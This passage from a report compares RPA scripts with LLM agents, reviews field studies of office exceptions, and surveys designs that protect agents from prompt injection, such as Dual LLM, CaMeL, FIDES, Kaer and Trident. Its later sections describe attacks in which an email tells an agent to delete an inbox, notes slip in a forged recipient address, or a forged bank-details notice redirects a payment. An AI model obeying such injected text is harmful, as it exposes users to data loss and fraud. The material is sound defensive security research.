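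*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared a script built in UiPath, a leading RPA product, with an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The three tasks, taken from a website for RPA competitions, were copying data from a spreadsheet into a form whose fields change places each round, watching a share price until it fell below $70, and extracting details from four invoices.

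| Task | Script: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Script: time to build | Agent: time to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 40 min | did not finish |
| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 38 min | 10 min |
| Invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 240 min | 15 min |

The script was also faster, taking 20 seconds for the invoices while the agent took over three minutes. On the form whose fields moved, the agent found the right fields every time but failed because the application it ran in kept freezing. The script could also handle this form, because its developer knew in advance that the fields would move. On the invoices, the agent read the tables and images accurately but sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, which usually made the run fail.

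Ten runs are too few to establish a low failure rate. A script that failed 26% of the time would still complete ten runs in a row about one time in 20. Průcha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in reliability on either of the two tasks they could compare. They also built each automation only once. The four hours for the invoice script include an hour spent learning the text-recognition software and another correcting the developer's mistake.

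The difference in setup time still matters for rare work. Suppose the invoice task takes a clerk three minutes and comes up 20 times a year, or one hour in total. A script that takes four hours to build would need four years to save that much time, even if it never broke. An agent that takes 15 minutes to set up would make up that time in three months if it never failed. But with four failures in ten, someone has to check every result. If checking takes a minute and the clerk redoes the failures, the agent saves only 0.8 minutes per case and needs about 11 months to make up its setup time. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the agent saves nothing.

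The clinic's experiment gives a better idea of how consistent the two approaches are, because Schulz and colleagues repeated the whole set of patients. The script's accuracy changed by 0.4 percentage points between the two rounds, and the agent's by 3.5. In the first round, the agent missed five of the 71 reports it should have collected. A week later, with the same patients and an unchanged portal, it missed none. The researchers don't know why. (They also report that the agent downloaded everything for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five missing reports.)

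This happened even though Schulz and colleagues had given the agent little freedom. Its instructions required it to list all of a patient's relevant exams before opening any, so that it would not get stuck in a loop. Ordinary code determined which documents were acceptable, saved the files and checked for duplicates. Schulz and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with fixed code for the critical steps and the model to navigate the screen.

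Both experiments used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the success rates probably understate what current agents can do. Inconsistency may be slower to disappear. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) note that some agents now surpass people on certain tasks, yet may fail when repeating a task they have already completed. Using OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks for testing agents, they examined randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's approach between runs. They found that reliability depends on both how the task is specified and how much the agent's behaviour varies. They recommend letting agents ask about unclear instructions and favouring strategies that stay stable across runs. For a company, a script that always fails on the same cases can be easier to manage than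 an agent that fails on different ones each week, because staff can learn which cases to check.

RPA companies have mostly responded by combining robots with agents. An early proposal, *ProAgent* (2023), had language models construct the workflow and make decisions while it ran. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established automation platforms now let users insert an agent as one block in a workflow, for instance to summarise incoming messages, draft replies to customers or route messages to the right member of staff. UiPath says its version uses robots for precise and stable work, agents for decisions, and people for the cases that agents escalate. This is the vendor's description and contains no evidence of how many cases go to each.

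Agents therefore seem likely to take over some of the work that van der Aalst left to people, mainly where a few cases a year didn't justify the cost of writing a script. They help less with his other reason for leaving work to people. If a payment depends on what a supplier said on the phone, even a better model won't have that information unless someone writes it down. A model also can't give an approval that the law requires from a person.

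Rare cases are also difficult for plan-constrained agents, because the plan is least likely to include a suitable branch for such cases. An agent that handles them well usually has to read the case before deciding what to do, which gives up the protection against prompt injection that fixing the plan was meant to provide. A workflow with an agent in one block keeps more of that protection, since a malicious email can at worst make the agent write a bad summary or choose the wrong existing route. But if no route suits the case, it goes to a person, as it did with the older robots.

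## Field studies of exceptions in offices

Event logs, forecasts and the failure rates of robots show how often work leaves its usual path, but they seldom show why. To find out, a few researchers have watched office workers handle cases and asked them to explain what they were doing. Two of these studies cover invoice payment and order processing, the same kinds of work as in the paint company's log.

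### An invoice with a missing page

In the summer of 1979, Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, recorded conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes the office's fixed procedure for paying bills. The office filed a copy of each purchase order and waited for the receiving department to mark off the goods. When the supplier's invoice arrived, a clerk matched it with the purchase order and the receiving record and checked prices, quantities and tax. The office then paid the bill and filed everything behind a copy of the check.

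The case Suchman describes began with a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving department had marked all eight items as delivered, but the file contained invoices for only items 3 and 8. Yet the supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would settle the whole order. Either the company had already paid for items 1, 2, 4 and 5 without keeping a proper record, or the supplier was wrong.

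The clerk and her supervisor searched the folder of past payments. Then the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only the second page of a longer one. Its $117 tax would have been at least 25% of the price of the three units listed, so page one must have covered the four other items. That meant the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to offer to pay the supplier for items 6 and 7 in exchange for the missing page.

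Staff in this office often completed a record after they had acted. Suchman regards this as part of the job rather than as faking, because the procedure requires an orderly record showing that the payment was justified. In her view, the "smooth flow" of paper is the result that office workers aim for, and their work consists of producing it. In an event log built from the finished file, the only visible irregularity might be a late payment.

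### Plans as a resource

Suchman concludes that a standard procedure specifies the outcome of the work, but not necessarily the steps to reach it. The rule about matching invoices with orders gave the clerk and her supervisor a goal and identified the relevant documents, but it didn't include looking for a page number or comparing the tax with the price. Fikes and Henderson, computer scientists at the same research center, had argued in 1980 that carrying out an office procedure differs in kind from a computer executing a program. People often have to work out the next step from the purpose of the task and what they know about the world.

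In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 research report that she developed into a 1987 book, Suchman extends the argument to human action in general. She argues that people respond to each other and to circumstances as they arise, and that plans derive from this activity. The view she criticises holds that people form a plan first and the plan determines what they do. Suchman still considers plans an important resource, but gives them less weight than the older theory does. She thinks nobody can settle in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation where it might be applied.

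However, many procedures do run as written. One of the private logs from the section on event logs has 739 cases that all went through the same six steps, and software robots complete routine cases every day without interpreting anything. Mourão and Antunes, in *A Collaborative Framework for Unexpected Exception Handling*, treat both positions as parts of a range. At one end, a model of the work is a script that people are supposed to follow, an idea they take from the researcher Schmidt. At the other end, it is what Suchman calls a map, which shows people where they are and what they could do next.

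Suchman's evidence can't show how much office work belongs at each end. She analysed a single case, which began with a past-due invoice that she describes as a formal notice of trouble. But her argument partly explains why some procedures run smoothly. If designers treat the work as a series of fixed steps, she writes, people have to do the interpreting before a case enters the system. The developers at the Brazilian breast clinic did much the same when they explored the laboratory's portal and adapted their script to its quirks.

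She also thought full automation of such work was neither possible nor desirable. That looks less certain now, since a current AI agent could probably notice the words "page 2" and check the tax. But it would have to read the invoice first, and a plan-constrained agent commits to its steps before doing so.

### A hundred people checking orders

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied exceptions on a much larger scale. They define an exception as any case that a computer system can't process correctly without manual intervention. This definition is broader than the one used so far because it includes cases for which staff had a well-practised routine.

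The company, a Fortune 100 manufacturer that asked to remain anonymous, built large electronics systems to order. Its software was supposed to take orders from the sales department, work out how the parts fitted together, assign each part to a plant and schedule production with little human help. In practice, 100 employees checked about 100,000 orders a year, roughly four per person per working day. Strong and Miller interviewed managers and expert staff, observed the work for eight days and used the company's records of about 1,000 orders. They identified eight major types of exception.

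| Exception | Typical example | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Priority request | A salesperson phones to ask for faster treatment | Conflicting goals |
| Administrative details | The shipping address is missing | Conflicting goals, some mistakes |
| Technical details | The order leaves product options open | Conflicting goals, some mistakes |
| Configuration | The software can't fit a component into the product | Software out of step with company rules |
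| Plant assignment | The software picks the wrong plant for a part | Rules changed as the company added and merged plants |
| Scheduling | The software picks a month, and a person has to pick the week | Software out of date |
| Transfer | The production system rejects an order because its parts list is incomplete | Mistakes in the data |
| Changed order | The customer wants a different delivery date | Conflicting goals |

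Every order had at least one exception because someone had to choose its production week, which was more a gap in the software than an unexpected event. Of the eight types of exception, three affected only 1 or 2% of orders each, and the other five each affected between 10% and 100%.

Human error explained only part of three types of exceptions. Many exceptions were legitimate requests, such as a customer's change of plan. Others were workarounds, such as the "soft" orders that salespeople submitted to meet revenue targets, which named the right product but left out details. The factory often accepted these orders because it didn't need every detail to start production and wanted work when it had no backlog.

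Official policy allowed none of this. Orders had to be complete, the company processed them first come, first served, and customers could not change them within 30 days of delivery. But customers could always refuse a delivery, and experienced staff knew from memory which customers were too important to keep waiting. Under a plan based on the official rules, the company would have turned away requests it wanted to meet.

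When the company built these rules into its software, the exceptions continued and took longer to handle. For example, staff had to resubmit some changed orders as new orders. Two compromises appear to have worked better. The company limited priority orders to 10% of the total, which seemed acceptable to both sales and manufacturing, and added a code to mark orders as soft.

The company was also introducing expert systems, programs that apply rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. Its policy required such a system to handle at least 95% of cases before going into service, a standard close to plan coverage as described in the first section. A system for assigning medium-sized products to plants handled about 98% correctly. The one for large products went into service at only 80%, because the remaining orders were complex, uncommon and perhaps unique. Management was unhappy, but Strong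 and Miller suspect that the developers and staff had judged the last 20% not worth automating. The configuration system also handled 98% of orders, and it showed technicians why it had stopped on the rest. Its exceptions therefore took less work to resolve than wrong plant assignments, which staff could find only by scanning every line of every order.

About 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, left the department with an exception that the staff hadn't caught. Most of these surfaced in manufacturing, but some customers received products that were late or didn't work. Experts processed 1.5 times as many orders as novices, partly because novices had to ask around for information that nobody had written down. Strong and Miller worried about where future experts would come from if computers took over the simple cases people learn from.

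These percentages don't generalize to other workplaces, because Strong and Miller chose a process that they knew had frequent exceptions, and the rates depended on this company's sales targets, plants and the age of its software. Other workplaces are more likely to have the same causes of exceptions than the same rates.

### Rare work and unwanted work

How often an exception occurs doesn't determine whether it is right or wrong. Van der Aalst sorts behaviour by both frequency and desirability. The grid below is his, with examples from Strong and Miller's company.

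| | Desired | Undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | An order goes through the standard steps | The software assigns a part to the wrong plant |
| Rare | Staff work out by hand where to build a large, unusual system | The link between two computer systems fails |

Van der Aalst blames many IT problems on designers who consider only frequent, desired behaviour. Some variation comes from mistakes and rework, and some from people solving problems that nobody planned for. Undesired behaviour can also be common without the people in charge knowing.

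An event log shows how often each path occurs, but someone has to decide which paths are desirable, and colleagues may disagree. At Strong and Miller's company, salespeople saw a priority order as good service, while factory staff saw it as a disruption. A plan based only on the most common paths would have included the routine correction of plant assignments, which the company wanted to eliminate, and left out the unusual large orders, which it wanted to keep.

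### Expected and unexpected exceptions

Researchers who design workflow software also ask whether anyone could have foreseen an exception. Mourão and Antunes credit Eder and Liebhart with the standard distinction between expected exceptions, which designers can predict, and unexpected ones, which they can't. As Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, in *Workflow Exception Patterns*, point out, designers can specify a response only to an expected type. (Like Strong and Miller, they use "exception" in the broader sense.)

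Russell and colleagues reviewed research and commercial systems and sorted the events that software can detect into five groups:

- a task fails, for instance because a program crashes
- a deadline passes
- a person or a piece of data that the task needs is unavailable
- a signal arrives from outside the task
- the case breaks a rule that should always hold

For each type of exception, the designer decides what happens to the task, what happens to the rest of the case, and whether to undo or compensate for any effects. If a clerk misses a deadline, for example, the system might give the task to a colleague and let the rest of the case continue, without undoing or compensating for anything. Russell and colleagues list 15 options for the task and three for each of the other two decisions. That gives 135 combinations, though many make no sense for a given type of exception.

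An expected exception can still be hard to predict in a particular case. Russell and colleagues note that a designer can provide for an outside signal without knowing whether or when it will arrive. In the first section's terms, such events are enumerable even if they aren't forecastable.

However, knowing the type of event may not be enough to choose the response. The past-due invoice in Suchman's study was a missed deadline, which any designer would expect. A branch in the workflow could have sent it to a clerk for investigation, but could hardly have included instructions to look for a missing first page unless someone had met that problem before.

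Mourão and Antunes therefore prefer a continuum to a strict division. In some cases, the organisation has a rule for the event but nobody can find it. In others, it has a rule for the normal event that doesn't quite fit, which seems the best description of Suchman's invoice. The organisation has no rule only in what they call "true exceptions". They add that designers deliberately leave out some situations they can foresee, because including everything would make the model too complicated, so the model has no branch for these situations when they occur.

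Mourão and Antunes argue that people rarely diagnose an unexpected exception fully before they start dealing with it. A doctor may add a test to learn more about a patient, and the result may change both the diagnosis and the treatment. They designed their software to let staff keep alternating between diagnosis and action, with help from colleagues and from tools outside the system. This approach suits open-ended problems, but it means that staff don't settle the steps beforehand.

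### Four ways to bend a plan

Workflow researchers have developed several ways to handle cases that don't fit the plan. *Process Flexibility*, by Schonenberg, Mans and colleagues, groups them into four types.

| Remedy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee the branch | The designer puts alternative paths in the plan | If the goods have arrived, pay the invoice; if not, hold it |
| Permit a deviation | One case departs from the plan, which stays the same | In an emergency, a nurse assesses a patient before anyone registers them |
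| Leave a part unspecified | The plan has a gap that someone fills during the case | The plan says "investigate the claim", and the investigator chooses the steps |
| Change the plan while it runs | Someone rewrites the plan for one or more cases already under way | A company drops a credit check, including for orders in progress |

The first remedy requires the most foresight. With the other three, someone can decide after seeing the case, although the designer may limit the choice. For instance, the plan might let an investigator choose only from procedures the company has already approved, or it might allow a new one. In an office, a trusted employee usually makes this choice, but an AI agent that made it after reading the case would be open to prompt injection.

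Permission to deviate also doesn't make mistakes reversible. Some workflow systems let a user "undo" a task, which moves the case back to where it was before the task. Schonenberg and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily reverse the task's effects, since a letter, for example, can't be unsent.

A designer can also allow every sequence of tasks except those that break a stated rule, instead of listing the allowed sequences as usual. Unusual cases are then easy to accommodate because the designer doesn't have to list them. But if the designer forgets a rule, the system permits something harmful, whereas forgetting a path in an ordinary plan only stops the work.

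Schonenberg and colleagues tested four systems, ADEPT1, YAWL, FLOWer and Declare, and found that none offered the full range of remedies. FLOWer, for example, handled deviations well but provided no way to leave part of the plan unspecified or to change the plan during a case. The researchers had chosen these systems for their support of flexibility, which excluded classical workflow systems and most commercial products.

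### What workflow systems achieved

A workflow management system passes each case to the right person or program according to a model of the process. Reijers, Vanderfeesten and van der Aalst (2016), in *The effectiveness of workflow management systems*, followed ten Dutch organisations that planned to introduce such systems for 25 processes between 2001 and 2012. The organisations included insurers, a bank, municipalities and a home-care agency.

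Seven of the 25 processes, in five organisations, ended up running fully on a workflow system. One of the other organisations abandoned its project after it ran late and over budget. The rest stopped when the managers who had supported the work left, when the organisation got a new owner, or both. Reijers and colleagues found that technical problems and disappointing performance were not the main reasons. The 28% success rate is therefore as poor a measure of how predictable the work was as the failure rates of RPA projects. It also can't be generalised to workplaces elsewhere, because it comes from ten volunteer organisations in one country.

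For the seven processes that changed over, Reijers and colleagues measured how long an average case took from arrival to completion, how much of that time it spent waiting, how many minutes people worked on it, and how busy the staff were. They simulated the old process under the new conditions and compared it with a simulation of the new process. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because an organisation that becomes more efficient may cut staff and lose some of the speed it gained.

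They could do this reliably for five processes. The working time per case fell in all five, by between 13% and 77%, and the total time fell in four, by between 20% and 67%. These large gains came from systems that mostly preserved the existing procedure. Project managers in all five successful organisations said it had helped to avoid a drastic redesign and to have support staff who responded quickly when users reported problems.

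The fifth process, updating personnel records at the home-care agency, had the largest fall in working time but took 147% longer overall. The agency had let departments enter their own data and had added a step in which a manager approved each change. Managers gave this routine check a low priority, and one change waited almost six weeks for approval. The agency considered the delay acceptable because the process saved so much work. Its chief executive linked the problem to the arrival of several new managers, who weren't fully aware that they had to check a screen now and then.

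The simulation failed for invoices at one of the municipalities, where the workflow system gave staff a lot of flexibility. Of 3,979 invoices, 1,000 followed one path and the other 2,979 followed 553 others. The next invoice had at most a 14% chance of following a new path, by the limit used in the section on event logs. Even so, the best simulation produced total times about 25% shorter than the real ones. Reijers and colleagues think complex but rare cases are hard to represent in a general model and still affect how long the work takes. After the change, invoices spent 17% less time in the office, but people spent 24% more time working on each one.

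At the other municipality, the workflow system recorded an average of 12.6 minutes of work per appeal against official decisions. Observation showed that this figure was unreliable because staff did much of the work outside the system, then used it to sign off steps they had already completed. Some also left the program open after they had finished, so it kept counting time. The managers were surprised to learn this and began to enforce proper use. Until then, a researcher with only the log would have concluded that staff were following the procedure.

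## How plan-constrained agents work

Plan-constrained agents use separate language models to read documents and to decide what to do about them. When an agent processes an invoice, for example, one model decides on the steps without ever reading the invoice, and the other reads the invoice but can't take any steps. Willison (2023) proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* as a way to build a reasonably safe assistant while nobody knows how to stop prompt injection itself.

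### One request, two models

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise their latest email. In Willison's design, a privileged model receives the request. It can use tools, such as those for fetching and sending email, but it reads only the user's words and other trusted text. It first requests the latest email. A controller, which is ordinary software and not a language model, fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1` from a quarantined model, which has no tools. The controller inserts the email's text into this request, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user.

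If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only return a bad summary. The privileged model must not read that summary, because the summary could repeat the malicious instruction. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model. Several later designs depend on this idea.

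Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". Developers would have to write complicated software in which one mistake could leak untrusted text to the privileged model. An attacker could also still trick the user into pasting malicious text into a request.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes another weakness. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with the paper's example, in which a user wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. Anyone who can write in the notes could get the model to return a different address. Every step of the plan would be right, but the document would go to a stranger, just as a legitimate "pay" step can send money to a forged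 account number.

The DeepMind team built CaMeL to deal with this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. If the quarantined model took Bob's address from an email, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, which might allow sending only to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others. A policy for invoices could allow an account number from the company's supplier records but not one from the invoice itself.

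CaMeL therefore uses the program to protect the choice of actions, and the policies to protect the values used in those actions. The program is the same for any kind of work, but someone has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with users' tendency to approve everything after enough requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he finds such policies hard to think through.

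Other researchers have tried to close smaller gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because some of its features make it hard to prove beforehand where a program will send data. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions, which would presumably also make plans easier for a person to review. *SPA* (2026) describes ACE, a system that also hides the names and descriptions of installed tools from the planner, since an outsider may have written them. The planner describes the kind of tool it needs, and a separate stage finds an installed tool that matches.

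### From fixed menus to replanning

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They describe six patterns that limit an agent so that text it has read can't trigger a harmful action. The table lists some of these patterns alongside other systems, ordered by how much each one fixes before the agent reads anything.

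| Design | What someone must foresee | What outside content can't do | What happens at an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Every action users may need | Influence the model's choice of action | The user gets no help, or the model picks the nearest item |
| Fixed sequence | Every step, in order | Add, remove or reorder steps | The next step runs anyway, or fails |
| Branching plan | Every situation that needs different steps | Add steps or branches | The plan stops, or follows the nearest branch |
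| One step at a time, with untrusted values hidden | Useful questions and their possible answers | Put its own words in front of the planner | The planner tries another question, or opens the text and loses the use of risky tools |
| Restricted replanning | Reasons for failure, permitted repairs, or limits on actions | Take the agent beyond those limits | The planner revises the plan, or the system asks the user |

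Agents with a menu, a sequence or a branching plan are plan-constrained in the strict sense. An agent that replans, or plans one step at a time, chooses some actions after reading untrusted content, but the designs in the table limit how much of that content reaches the planner.

A customer-service chatbot with a fixed menu might give customers a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. The language model only matches the customer's words to a menu item and never receives the results of the action. An accounts department could build a similar menu, with an item such as "process this invoice" that starts an ordinary script. The agent would then be safe from instructions in the invoice, but the script would have the same trouble with freight charges as any other software robot.

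An agent with a fixed sequence can follow a different list of steps for each request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry could change the text of the email, but not the recipient or the number of emails. A fixed sequence would work badly for paying invoices, because it would reach the "pay" step whether or not the amounts matched.

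Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a pattern for handling many documents. To find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, an agent can give each file to a separate quarantined model that outputs only whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is added to the list of invoices. The plan doesn't depend on the number of files, just as a loop over the paint company's receipts works for 12 or 300.

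### When one sequence is enough

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an exact condition for when a fixed sequence can work. Let D be the set of states that the data might be in, such as all the possible contents of an inbox. For each state d, let T(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every T(d), or

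⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Sending a colleague a summary of the three latest emails is data-independent. The summary will differ from day to day, but the steps are always to fetch, summarise and send. Creating a calendar event if one of the emails requests a meeting is data-dependent, because whether the agent should create the event depends on what the emails say.

Costa and colleagues applied this distinction to AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated tasks while attackers try to mislead them. Only 5% of its workspace tasks, such as handling email and calendars, are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks, because many of those involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. *Trident* (2026) counts 20 of the benchmark's 97 tasks as data-dependent. A good result on AgentDojo therefore mostly reflects performance on tasks that a fixed sequence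 of steps could complete.

Data dependence doesn't rule out a branching plan, though. One "if" is enough for the meeting request, because the plan's author can foresee both possibilities. In the terms of the first section, such a task is enumerable but not forecastable.

### Observe, verify, act

An agent that works through a screen needs many more branches, because it also has to deal with login pages, pop-ups and buttons that aren't where the planner expected. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of work and called the result CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner writes the whole program before the agent looks at the screen. At run time, the program repeatedly has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks the description against a condition the planner predicted, and then acts. A simplified plan for the invoice might be:

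```
screen = observe("What is open in the accounts program?")
if not verify(screen, "the requested invoice is open"):
    escalate("Could not reach the invoice")

invoice = read_values("order number and total amount")
order = look_up_order(invoice.order_number)

if order is missing:
    escalate("No purchase order")
elif not order.goods_received:
    hold("Waiting for delivery")
elif invoice.amount != order.amount:
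    escalate("Amounts differ")
else:
    button = find("the Pay button for this invoice")
    if button is missing:
        escalate("No Pay button")
    click(button)
    result = observe("What does the page show now?")
    if not verify(result, "the payment went through"):
        escalate("Payment not confirmed")
```

`escalate` ends the run and passes the case to a person, and `hold` stops the run until the goods arrive. The quarantined model supplies the description of the screen, the values on the invoice and the position of the button, but it can't add a line to the program. An invoice with a freight charge goes to a person because the amounts differ. If a notice about an expired session covers the invoice, the first check fails and the case also goes to a person, although a longer plan could have included a step to log in again.

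Control-flow integrity does not stop false observations from selecting a wrong branch that is already in the plan.

Real plans for screens are much longer than this one. Foerster and colleagues compared them with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where agents call named tools such as "send email" instead of finding buttons. The screen plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, versus 52 lines and fewer than four branches for the AgentDojo plans. More than nine in ten branches in the screen plans depended on something that happened on the screen, while most in the AgentDojo plans depended only on values inside the plan, such as a loop counter. About half of the steps in the screen plans were fallbacks that a given run never used.

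The planner gets some of these branches from its standing instructions. Foerster and colleagues noticed that nearly every browser task involves the same routines, such as dismissing a cookie banner or checking whether a browser is open, so they wrote advice on these into the instructions. They also told the planner to look for each button in both the picture of the screen and the page's underlying structure, and to try several descriptions, so that a different wording on a button is less likely to stop the run.

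Preparing the planner for the layout of a particular website is harder. One OSWorld task starts on drugs.com and asks the agent to browse the natural products database. The right page is several menus down, and a planner that has never seen the menus has to guess the path. Planners often searched the web instead, where they might find a different natural products database. Foerster and colleagues gave the planners general advice, such as staying on the open site and moving from broad categories to narrow ones. They note that even people may need many attempts to find their way around a website.

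The published plan for this task also shows how an agent can continue after an exception without anyone noticing. The plan has branches for starting on a website, on the desktop and on an empty browser page. If the screen matches none of these, the agent still tries to type a web search. That is harmless for browsing, but a plan for paying invoices should stop.

### How small gaps in coverage add up

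A long plan can fail at any point where it has no suitable branch. Suppose a run passes 20 decision points, and the plan covers the situation at each one 99% of the time. If the gaps are independent, 82% of runs (0.99²⁰) get through without an interruption. At 95% coverage per point, only 36% (0.95²⁰) do.

So even with 99% coverage at each of the 20 points, 18% of runs meet a situation the plan doesn't cover. That is close to the one-in-five rate at which the accounts department in the first section would probably go back to using clerks. To cover 95% of runs, the plan would need a suitable branch about 99.7% of the time at each point.

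Twenty decision points is a plausible number for screen work. The plans that Foerster and colleagues analysed contained an average of 24 branches that depended on the quarantined models' answers. A single run doesn't reach all of them. If it reaches 12, 89% of runs would be uninterrupted at 99% coverage and 54% at 95% coverage.

The independence assumption is probably wrong because the same awkward cases may cause trouble at several points, as with the chain of five robots. More runs would then finish than the calculation suggests.

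Some limits hold however the gaps are distributed. The share of runs interrupted is at most the sum of the gap rates at all the points, and at least the highest rate at any single point. With 99% coverage at 20 points, between 80% and 99% of runs finish without interruption. With 95% coverage, anywhere from 0% to 95% do. The assumption about how gaps are distributed therefore matters little for a very thorough plan but a great deal for a mediocre one.

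Fallbacks help if they fail for different reasons. If two ways of finding a button each work 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one works 99.75% of the time. Over 20 such steps, the share of uninterrupted runs would rise from 36% to 95%. But a second way of finding the "Pay" button doesn't help when a freight charge appears that the plan has no branch for and the agent shouldn't pay yet.

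### Choosing each step without reading the text

The planner in FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time and learns something from each result, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Before the planner sees a result, the software replaces untrusted values with variable names, as Willison's controller did, and leaves trusted values visible.

For the meeting request, the planner fetches the emails, but their text stays hidden from it. It then has a quarantined model check whether any of them requests a meeting, allowing only yes or no as an answer. The planner opens the answer and, if it is yes, has a quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable. It then creates the event without seeing these details. The emails have influenced the choice of steps by at most one bit. The planner could also allow a choice from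 a list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

The planner can decide what to do after it sees an answer, but it first has to think of a question whose possible answers include the right one. If an email asks for something that isn't among those answers, the planner can ask another question or open the hidden text. Once it opens the text, FIDES, Costa and colleagues' software, marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and a policy can then block any consequential action the planner proposes. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed to complete were blocked this way, as its designers intended.

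Hiding values protects an agent less if the planner can ask unlimited questions about them. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to screens, they found that hiding every value left the planner unable to react to anything, so it could in effect only follow a fixed sequence. They therefore let it read yes-or-no answers about the hidden text. But with enough answers about the same text, a planner could reconstruct all of it, including any malicious instruction. To prevent this, they limited each run to 15 screen actions and 70 calls of any kind, and each hidden value to five uses.

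Another way to protect an agent is to permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines this rule, and a computer-checked proof shows that it is enough against injections that aim at a single action and follow a schedule fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey an injection. The rule suits an agent that reads untrusted text at the end of a task, for example to write a report. It doesn't suit an agent that pays invoices, because the agent would lose its payment tool when it read the invoice.

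### When the data contain the steps

*Trident* distinguishes three degrees in how much a request leaves the choice of actions to a document. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late specifies the whole action. A request for help with the tasks in Jane's email about a party buffet specifies the source and the topic, but not what to do. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only the source.

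Even a better planner could not list the steps for this last request beforehand, because an email can ask for anything. The user has also given the system no way to tell Jane's wishes from a sentence that someone else added, so *Trident* concludes that no policy can always separate the two. A defence can at most prevent harm and leave the rest to the user.

The middle category contains a lot of ordinary office work. In *Trident*'s main example, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, and the user wants the agent to do what the caterer asks, pay from the team account and report back. The email includes an invoice and a few other requests. A plan fixed beforehand would keep the agent from following a false notice of new bank details, but the agent couldn't complete the task, because the caterer's requests aren't known until someone reads the email.

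Companies can make such work more predictable by listing the usual types of request, much as Strong and Miller sorted a manufacturer's exceptions into eight types. An agent could have a fixed plan for each type and use a quarantined model to choose which type a request belongs to. The types would cover only the requests someone had thought of, and even an email asking for two unrelated things might cause trouble.

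### The security cost of replanning

An agent is easiest to mislead when it replans after an exception. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither simple way of handling exceptions works well. A plan that anticipates every failure becomes too complicated to check, or allows so much that it hardly restricts the agent. A planner that rewrites the plan after reading what went wrong is open to prompt injection again.

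Kaer coordinates several agents, any of which may be malicious. When an agent can't finish its part of a task, it chooses from a fixed list of reasons, such as a refused login, a missing file or information it couldn't find. The planner receives the reason but none of the agent's own words. It can repair the unfinished part of the plan with seven operations, including repeating a step, rewording its instructions, giving it to another agent and inserting a new step. The new plan must satisfy the same policies as the old one, and the user must approve any tool that the task's policy didn't allow. Kaer also limits the number of repairs.

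If an invoice had no order number, for example, an agent could report that its input lacked a required value, and the planner could add a step to look up the number in the order system. If a freight charge caused a mismatch, the agent could report that two amounts contradicted each other but couldn't mention freight, so the planner would have to guess what to check.

Tests of Kaer give some idea of how much free replanning weakens protection against attacks. Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks that required a change of plan and had one agent try to misdirect that change. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a system that replanned freely from the agents' messages blocked 35% of the attacks, while Kaer blocked 92%. The free system also lacked Kaer's restrictions on tools and repairs, so replanning can't explain the whole difference. Most attacks that succeeded against Kaer used false results from steps that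 an agent had reported as complete, and these results triggered no replanning.

Some systems let the agent read everything, then check the actions it proposes. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner lists the actions it expects, using only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. The system blocks any tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the details differ, another language model decides whether they fit the user's intention. In Google's Chrome browser, the planning model reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable, and a separate model checks the actions it proposes.

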